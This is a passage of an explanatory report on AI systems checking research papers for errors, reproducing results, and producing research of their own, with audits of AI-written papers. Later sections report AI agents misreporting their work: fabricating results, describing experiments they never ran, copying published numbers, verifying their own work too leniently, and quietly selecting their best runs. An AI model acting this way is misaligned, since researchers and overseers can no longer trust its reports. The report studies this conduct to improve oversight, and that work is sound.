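Weaker models miss much more. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two of them on 145 errors. The better one caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, but neither caught any of the reversed trends.

Consistent numbers can still be false, for instance if someone made up the data.

### Errors of reasoning

An AI system can also read a paper the way a reviewer does, looking for unsuitable methods, errors in derivations and misquoted sources. It needs the full text and, to check for misquotation, the cited papers.

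In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, the best system on the astrophysics papers caught 71% of the planted errors, and a different system was best on the machine learning papers, catching 81%. Human reviewers for the BMJ found about a third of the major errors planted in their test papers, although those errors were different in kind. The AI results depended heavily on the model and the instructions. One leading model caught 12% of the astrophysics errors when asked in a single sentence for a referee report, and 37% with detailed instructions. Misquoted sources were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics. A system that had to fetch and read the cited papers caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%.

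*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI systems find errors in economics papers that evaluate policies, and found that newer models do better. When a paper contained one error, the best detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% in the 18 months to July 2026. The lowest cost of catching half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. In medicine, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99% in a test of spotting methodological errors in clinical studies and beat the human participants, according to Гоменюк (2026) of the Russian science magazine N + 1.

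A system that detects 99% of the errors in a benchmark may find a smaller share of the errors in the literature. The economics benchmark covers only the types of error on its list, and detection fell when a paper contained several errors at once. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe AI reviewers that reliably caught technical problems in student projects but missed problems of interpretation and context.

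An AI reviewer can also raise doubts that it can't settle by reading the paper. It might object that the comparison group in the invented desk experiment was idle, but only another experiment could show whether that affected the result.

### Rerunning code on shared data

When authors share their data and code, an AI agent can install the right software, repair broken file paths, run the code and compare the output with the published tables. People can do this too, but it is slow. *PaperRepro* (2026) notes that reproducing 110 social science papers took 347 researchers.

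In about two years, AI agents went from mostly failing to reproduce papers' results from their code and data to almost always succeeding. CORE-Bench tests agents on this task with papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. In 2024, the best agent solved 19% of the hardest tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark. Before the corrections, 15 tasks contained mistakes and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading an answer from a saved results file.

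Agents also do well on papers that nobody selected for being reproducible. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) sampled 384 papers from three leading political science journals. Their system couldn't get usable materials for 133 of them. It matched every estimate in the main regression tables for 237 of the other 251 (94%).

Machine learning papers seem to be harder to reproduce. 程 (2026) of the Chinese outlet QbitAI reports that a US company audited papers presented as talks at ICML 2026, a leading conference. The company's AI agent reproduced over 80% of the claims in only eight of the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. Some code lacked essential files, and four papers relied on AI models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can rerun those experiments. The audit also found that one paper advertised a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's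 parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

The largest experiment comparing people with AI used much older models. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and the AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and weren't allowed to read the paper themselves.

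| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Teams that proposed a good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The 37% figure is out of date, since the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. AI-assisted teams also found fewer major errors, and that result may still matter because people who trust a newer model may also check less closely themselves. All the teams had trouble finding coding errors, and the average team missed 85% of the known ones. In a small 2026 trial with 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people reproduced results in less than half the time when they worked with an agent.

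An AI agent that can see the published result may copy it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers, including ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Claude Code got 93% of the tasks right and recognised all ten impossible ones. When it also had the published papers, it recognised only 63% of the impossible tasks and tended to report the paper's number instead. Automated checks should therefore hide the published results from the agent until it has finished.

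Even a perfect rerun repeats any mistake in the authors' script, such as scrambled group labels.

### Rewriting an analysis from its description

An agent that writes new code from a paper's methods section can catch many of the coding mistakes in the original analysis. It needs the data and a detailed enough description of the methods, but not the original code.

In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used an AI agent to try to reproduce the findings of 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. The agent reproduced 77% of 2,190 separate claims, most of them numbers, to within 5%. Data problems explained 60% of the 420 failures, while vague methods and the agent's own mistakes each explained about 11%. Some of the data problems are permanent. The registry dropped Detroit from its standard releases in 2022, so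 researchers can no longer reconstruct some older patient groups exactly.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) hid the code and the results from their agents. On 48 social science papers, the three best agents found effects in the same direction as the published estimates 85 to 91% of the time. Incomplete descriptions in the papers caused most of the errors. Human analysts had already reproduced all 48 papers using the original code, so agents would probably do worse on a random sample of papers.

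Agents have found it harder to rebuild whole machine learning experiments. Alizadeh and colleagues report that on PaperBench, a 2025 test based on papers from ICML 2024, the best agent scored 27% and human experts scored 41%. Those agents used models that are now well out of date.

A mismatch doesn't prove the paper is wrong. When human analysts in the SCORE project wrote their own code, they got exactly the published results less than half the time, according to Zimmer (2026) in the *New York Times*. But an agent that keeps trying until its numbers match isn't testing the paper. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) therefore bars the agent from choosing between interpretations of a paper by how close their results come to the published value.

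Once an agent has a working analysis, it can easily run robustness checks by changing one decision at a time. It is worse at judging which changes are reasonable. Liu and colleagues' agent flagged 55 of 579 reproduced findings as sensitive to a defensible change. Medical experts examined ten of the 55 and rejected nine, leaving one for further review. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which ran similar checks on ten management studies, warns against treating such results as automated verdicts.

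### New data, and predictions in place of it

None of these checks can show whether a finding would appear again in new data. An agent can't run an experiment that seats 400 students at messy desks. It can sometimes test an old claim on existing data, such as the results of a later election. Human teams did this for 66 of SCORE's 164 replications, and the other 98 (60%) needed newly collected data.

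Predicting which findings would replicate is a cheaper substitute for repeating the studies. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three early AI systems that couldn't tell replicable claims from the rest. People did better in SCORE, reaching at best 76 to 78% accuracy, according to Jones (2026).

The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition, the Predicting Replicability Challenge, in 2025 and 2026. Teams built automated systems that gave each claim a probability of replicating. The organisers scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives these figures:

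| Round | Claims scored | Claims that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the highest- and lowest-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 percentage points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The third round used health research instead of SCORE's claims, and the systems were too confident about the findings they rated highest. The results also somewhat overstate the systems' performance, because they show each team's best model, which nobody could have identified before the outcomes were known.

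Predictions this accurate would still help researchers choose what to replicate. In the second round, 33% of the lowest-rated claims replicated, so about 67 of 100 replications of such claims would fail, compared with 45 if the claims were chosen at random. But a low score only shows that a claim resembles others that failed. Roughly three in ten of the lowest-rated claims replicated in the last two rounds, so a journal that rejected papers for low scores would turn away many sound findings. Authors might also learn to write papers that score well without doing better research.

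### False alarms

Large AI searches of the literature have reported many errors, but many of these are minor or aren't errors at all. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 per paper, and at least one in 99% of papers. The researchers checked 316 flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83%), most of them minor. When they planted 90 errors, the system found 60% of them.

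The researchers agreed less with the system about which mistakes were serious. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the system labelled 76 as potentially serious and the researchers rated 86 as serious. Both lists included 62 of the same mistakes.

In November 2026 a widely shared post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had audited 50,000 astrophysics papers and found 872 major errors. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that the system had screened most of those papers only for problems such as plagiarism and leftover chatbot text, and had checked just 659 in detail. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first supposed error was a statement that simulations matched observations, which Torrey thought was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. Durrett complains that people had to spend time fixing AI's errors, although the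 project was meant to use AI to fix theirs.

Some models raise so many false alarms that their flags are useless. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three older models that anyone can download flagged "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given, and one did so for almost every article.

Even a fairly accurate system raises mostly false alarms if serious errors are rare. Suppose it screens 10,000 papers and 500 of them (5%) contain a serious error. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports a similar share for mathematics, where an AI search found major errors in 6% of 656 papers posted before August 2026.

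Say the system flags 80% of the flawed papers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the sound ones (its specificity). It then raises 400 true flags and 950 false ones:

share of flags that are right = 400 ÷ (400 + 950) = 30%

An expert has to resolve each flag. In the 2024 experiment, human-only teams of about three people took 82 minutes to reproduce selected results from a paper, which is nearly four hours of combined work. At four hours per flag, the 1,350 flags would take 5,400 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

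| Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Human hours | Hours per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 400 | 950 | 30% | 5,400 | 13.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 495 | 950 | 34% | 5,780 | 11.7 |
| 80% | 99% | 400 | 95 | 81% | 1,980 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 99% | 495 | 95 | 84% | 2,360 | 4.8 |
| 99% | 10% | 495 | 8,550 | 5% | 36,180 | 73.1 |

Screening is worthwhile even in the first row. Without it, experts spending four hours on every paper would need 40,000 hours, or 80 per error, and might well miss some errors. The workload with screening depends mostly on specificity, but benchmarks mainly measure sensitivity, the share of errors a system catches. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 99% finds 95 more errors but hardly changes the share of flags that are correct.

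Published false-positive rates can also understate how often sound papers are wrongly criticized. Zubeldia and colleagues report rates below 10% for most systems, but they counted individual criticisms, not papers. If each review contains ten criticisms and each criticism has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of sound papers will receive at least one false criticism.

A second AI system could recheck the flags. If it were as accurate as the system in the first row and its errors were independent, 320 true flags and 95 false ones would remain. Settling them would take 1,660 hours. But two models may misread the same passage in the same way. Bianchi and colleagues already used a second pass to remove false positives, and 17% of the flags they checked were still wrong.

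Experts also cannot rely on a system's confidence to tell when it needs help. The agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

### How many papers automation could reach

Access to data and materials now limits automated checking more than the ability of the models does. A rough estimate of the reach of each check combines the results above with SCORE's:

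| Check | What it needs | Papers within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of numbers, or reading for errors | the paper | nearly all |
| Rerunning the code | data and code | 65% in leading political science journals |
| Rewriting the analysis | data and a clear description | about a quarter in SCORE's broader sample |
| Replication with existing data | a suitable dataset that the original study didn't use | at least 4% in SCORE |
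| Replication with newly collected data | participants, equipment and people to do the work | few, with or without AI |

The 4% comes from SCORE, whose teams completed 66 replications using existing data from a pool of 1,500 eligible papers. The number of willing teams limited that total, so AI agents could probably complete more. Even 4% would be over ten times the estimated share of psychology papers that ever receive a direct replication, although replications in psychology usually require new participants.

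Journals can make the second and third checks possible for more papers by adopting rules on sharing data and code. Xu and Yang found that the share of political science papers they could fully reproduce rose from 30% to 80% after the three journals adopted such rules. The rules can't help with older papers whose authors have lost the files, or with medical records that the law keeps private.

Laboratory and field research will be the hardest to automate. An agent can reanalyse measurements from a mouse experiment in minutes, but breeding the mice needed to repeat it can take a year. Analysis alone also can't detect a contaminated cell sample that left no trace in the data.

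Some flags will stay unresolved because only the authors know what they did. A number that looks wrong may be a mistake, or it may come from a step they forgot to describe. An agent can write to thousands of authors in an afternoon, but it can't make them answer, and those who receive several false accusations may start to ignore correct ones.

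## Whether later use can catch errors in AI-generated research

Later use will probably catch only a small share of the errors in AI-generated research, as it does in human research. It works best when many people build on a finding and can easily tell whether it holds. AI adds a new difficulty, because the systems that build on a finding may miss the same errors as the system that produced it. But AI makes deliberate checks much easier, since a system can record everything it does and someone else can rerun the work.

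### The argument for relying on use

The case for relying on later use has five premises:

1. People or AI systems will build on the findings that matter.
2. If a finding is false, work that builds on it will visibly fail.
3. The users will trace the failure to the finding and report it.
4. They will do so before the error causes serious harm.
5. AI-generated research is like human research in all these respects.

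If these are all true, there is little need to check AI-generated findings deliberately. The first four are about research in general, so they can be tested against the record of human research.

Berry and colleagues' survey of economics papers showed that important findings tend to get used, and an error in an unused finding does little harm. But people can act on a finding without testing it. Suppose an AI-generated analysis concludes that better street lighting cuts burglary by 5%, and a town pays for new lights. If the true effect is zero, burglary will still rise or fall for other reasons, so the town won't be able to tell that the analysis was wrong.

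Work that builds on a false finding visibly fails in some fields but not in others. Laboratories that tried the NgAgo gene-editing tool found within months that it didn't work, while hundreds of papers built on false links between genes and depression without exposing the problem. An error can matter even when nothing visibly fails. The false depression links took up two decades of research, although a slightly wrong number may not matter much.

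The third premise, that users trace and report failures, has the least support. By a rough estimate, only one in eight of the groups that failed with NgAgo published the result. Even errors that anyone could confirm with a quick search often stay in the literature. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of invented references, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted when the team checked. The audit didn't establish how many of the references came from AI.

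AI users could improve on this, because an AI agent could post its code and logs within minutes of giving up on a finding. Other researchers would still need a place to find these reports and a way to tell whether the finding was false or the agent made a mistake.

Errors can also take years to find, as the false theorem about Higgs fields did. Most fields can tolerate such delays, because people can drop the finding and carry on. Delays matter more if AI systems can base dozens of new results on a false one in a week.

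### How often AI-generated papers are wrong

The fifth premise depends partly on how many errors AI-generated research contains and what kind they are. An early audit by Beel and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven AI-written papers.

The largest audit by human experts covers FARS, a system that chooses its own questions in AI research, runs the experiments and writes the papers. It produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *FARS*). The company that built it recruited volunteer researchers, who wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. The reviewers could see the code, logs and raw output, and flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 (28%). These included made-up results, descriptions of methods that the system hadn't used, and references to nonexistent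 work. The true share may be higher, because 45 of the reviewed papers had only one reviewer.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found a much higher rate, with 114 of 135 AI-generated papers (84%) failing an integrity check. Nine AI agents each worked on 15 research problems that scientists had proposed as follow-ups to their own papers. All the problems could be solved with code alone, and the agents had no time limit. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and in 68 the paper reported work that the agent hadn't done.

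This check was strict, since a paper that failed any one criterion failed overall. The judge was also an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the same 30.

Newer agents passed the integrity check far more often than older ones. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and its predecessor, Opus 5, on none. GPT-6 Astra was judging its own papers, but Claude also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest. But no agent wrote a paper that met all the scientists' conditions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both resulting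 papers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers from the *Into the Unknown* papers back to the agents' files. Of 211 reported results, 53 lacked support from the right source, but 47 of those were real numbers that an agent had mislabeled. For example, one agent reported an older method's score as the new method's, and another reported the result of a single run as the average of three.

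| Audit | What it covered | Who or what checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues | 7 papers | researchers | wrong or invented numbers in 4 |
| Tang and colleagues | 140 papers by FARS | volunteer experts with code and logs | integrity problems flagged in 39 (28%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 135 papers by nine agents | an AI judge with code and logs | 114 (84%) failed |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | 211 numbers from those papers | people with the agents' files | 53 (25%) not supported by the right source |

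Human papers contain many errors too. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of economics papers from leading journals. Bianchi and colleagues ran an AI checker on published papers about AI, and it found at least one potentially serious mistake in 24 to 36% of them, depending on where they appeared. The FARS rate is similar but only roughly comparable, because the FARS papers hadn't been through peer review and the experts who read them had logs that readers of human papers almost never see.

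AI-generated and human research may differ more in their kinds of error than in their error rates. A scientist who reports an experiment that never took place risks their career, which presumably keeps this rare. *Into the Unknown* found that half of the papers by the AI agents it studied reported work the agents hadn't done.

None of these audits tested the papers' conclusions on new data. A conclusion can be false even if the agent described its work accurately, and a mislabelled number doesn't necessarily make a paper's main claim wrong.

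### What changes when AI systems write and use the research

AI systems can produce findings faster than people can use them. One such system, FARS, wrote a paper every two and a half hours. If the number of people who build on findings doesn't grow as fast as the number of findings, each false finding will be used less often and its error will be less likely to be discovered.

AI systems could supply the missing users, but this helps only if they notice errors that the AI authors missed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that errors in AI-generated research will be more correlated than those in human research, because AI systems share training data, training methods and sometimes the underlying model. Suppose ten papers support a conclusion and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their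 errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%.

The closest evidence on shared blind spots comes from AI checkers, which read papers instead of building on them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93, including 22 of the 29 that the best one missed. Using a variety of systems therefore helps a lot. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Someone who tried to repeat the study might well notice the missing information, so later use could catch some errors that readers miss.

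An agent's checks of its own work offer much less protection. In one run that Lee and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run, but based the program on the same faulty schedule. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58.

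Good writing can also hide weak work. The experts who reviewed FARS papers rated them, on average, 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution on a four-point scale. AI reviewers may be easier to impress. One gave the FARS papers an average of 5.0 out of 10, compared with 3.2 from the human experts. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in tests designed to fool them. A user who finds a paper convincing will probably take longer to suspect it when their own project fails.

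The best reply is that capable models can read papers critically. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the best human one for 49% of papers, although the AI reviewers made some incorrect criticisms.

More worryingly, training may remove the errors people can see and leave the rest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI developers train models partly on human approval. If reviewers consistently miss a certain kind of error, training won't discourage it, so a model can keep making it without any intent to deceive.

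Suppose a model's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers and users could notice 80. Further training removes 90% of the noticeable errors and 10% of the others, leaving 8 noticeable errors and 18 hidden ones. The total has fallen about fourfold, from 100 to 26, but people who judge the model by the errors they notice will think it has improved tenfold. The hidden share of errors has also risen from 20% to 69%, so later use can expose at most 31% of those that remain.

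The audits fit this pattern but don't prove it. *Into the Unknown* found little crude cheating. Only two of the 135 papers presented results that the agent had typed into its code. Mismatches between a paper and its code were common, and readers can't see these without opening the files. However, careless reporting would produce the same pattern. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe a test in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result and barely mentioned the selection. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

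### What AI makes easier to check

An AI agent can save every command it runs and every result it gets, which few human researchers do. These records make errors much easier to find. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes a test by Luo and colleagues (2026) on a balanced set of sound and flawed AI-generated work. Audits were right 53.7% of the time when based on the generated paper alone, hardly better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time with the records of how the system had done the work.

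Auditors need complete records, but 128 of the 135 submissions in *Into the Unknown* lacked some of the required files or details. Auditors also need to check which experiment each number came from. An auditor who only searches the agent's files for each number would accept about 90% of the unsupported ones, because most of them appear somewhere in those files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. It accepted seven of the 53 unsupported numbers, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were correct. The program failed to confirm many correct numbers, so people would still have to check those.

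If AI-generated research is computational, another agent can often go beyond reproducing it and directly replicate it, by repeating the experiment with fresh simulated data or new random starting points. For a FARS paper, this should cost no more than the original $1,120. A formal proof allows an even stronger check, although somebody still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

These advantages support deliberately checking AI-generated research, but they don't make someone who merely relies on a finding more likely to discover that it is false.

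### Research that experiments can't soon test

The argument for relying on use is weakest for some research on AI itself. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and a leading proposal is to have AI agents do an increasing share of it. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divided research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it:

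| Kind of research | Example in alignment | How an error could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a measurable score | Training a model to cheat less often on coding tasks | The score doesn't improve |
| Ordinary science and mathematics | Testing whether a model will fake good behaviour during training | Another experiment gives a different result, or a proof fails |
| Conceptual research | Arguing that tests on today's models also apply to far more capable ones | Somebody finds a flaw by thinking about the argument |

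Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, because people have a good record of judging such work. Their record is much weaker on conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy or long-range forecasting, where experts often disagree. Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and using it to develop better ways of judging the rest.

Ordinary science also requires conceptual thinking, so companies will have commercial reasons to make AI good at it. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith accepts this point but replies that scientists can check their interpretations against a steady supply of new data. No such data exists for checking a conceptual argument about systems that don't exist yet.

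Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic about the testable work. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as weaker models or artificial tests of honesty. Someone then has to judge what those results imply for the real system, and no experiment settles that. An agent could also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested for deception.

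The bigger problem is that later use may reveal an error too late. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors in most fields. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible ether, until experiments showed that they were wrong. But if AI-generated research wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe, the first real test may come when the system is released. Carlsmith similarly argues that developers can try again if an error ruins an attempt to train a more capable model, but may not get a second chance after an error in the case for a system's safety.

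One partial solution is to rely only on AI-generated methods that people can test in advance, which *Automation collapse*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes from deferring to AI completely. One test compares a method's results with answers from people who have extra information. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that the right answers are known. Both tests would show how often agents are wrong before anyone depends on their conclusions, but only for questions that people can already answer.

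### A worked example

Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 findings, of which 30% are false. That is close to the share of FARS papers with flagged problems, although a flagged paper doesn't necessarily contain a false finding. Suppose also that later researchers put 10% of the findings to dependent use, five times each, and that each use of a false finding has a 5% chance of exposing the error and leading to a public report.

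Thirty of the 300 false findings get used. With five uses, the chance of exposing each one is 23%, so use exposes about seven errors and leaves 293. The other rows of this table change the assumptions about use:

| Findings used | Uses of each | Errors no user can see | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | none | 7 | 293 |
| 10% | 50 | none | 28 | 272 |
| 100% | 50 | none | 277 | 23 |
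| 100% | 50 | half | 149 | 151 |

In the last row, the average chance of exposure is still 5% per use, but half of the errors are invisible to every user, as they might be if the users were similar AI systems. Later use catches errors well only in the third row, where every finding has 50 users who share no blind spots.

In the first case, a random audit would give a better estimate of the share of false findings than the seven reported errors, which alone would suggest a share below 1%. Suppose experts choose 50 of the 1,000 findings at random and test each thoroughly, using the full records and, where possible, new data. If they always reach the right answer, they will find about 15 false ones. They can then estimate that about 30% of all the findings are false, with an uncertainty range of about 19% to 44%.

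The audit would leave about 278 false findings unidentified, but people would know roughly how many there were. The experts could also record whether each error would have made a later project fail, to estimate roughly how many errors later use could ever expose. Fifty such audits seem feasible, given that 55 volunteers wrote 282 reviews of FARS papers in about three weeks.

The auditors need to be different enough from the system that produced the findings to catch its errors. AI auditors that missed half of those errors would find only seven or eight false findings and estimate an error rate of about 15%, and no one could tell from the results that the estimate was too low.

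A 5% audit can also easily miss rare errors. If only 1% of the 1,000 findings were false, a sample of 50 would have about a 60% chance of including none of them. Finding no errors in the sample would show only that the error rate was probably below 6%. That might be good enough for a collection of exploratory studies. But if a decision to release a powerful AI system depended on 20 of the findings, people would need to check all 20.
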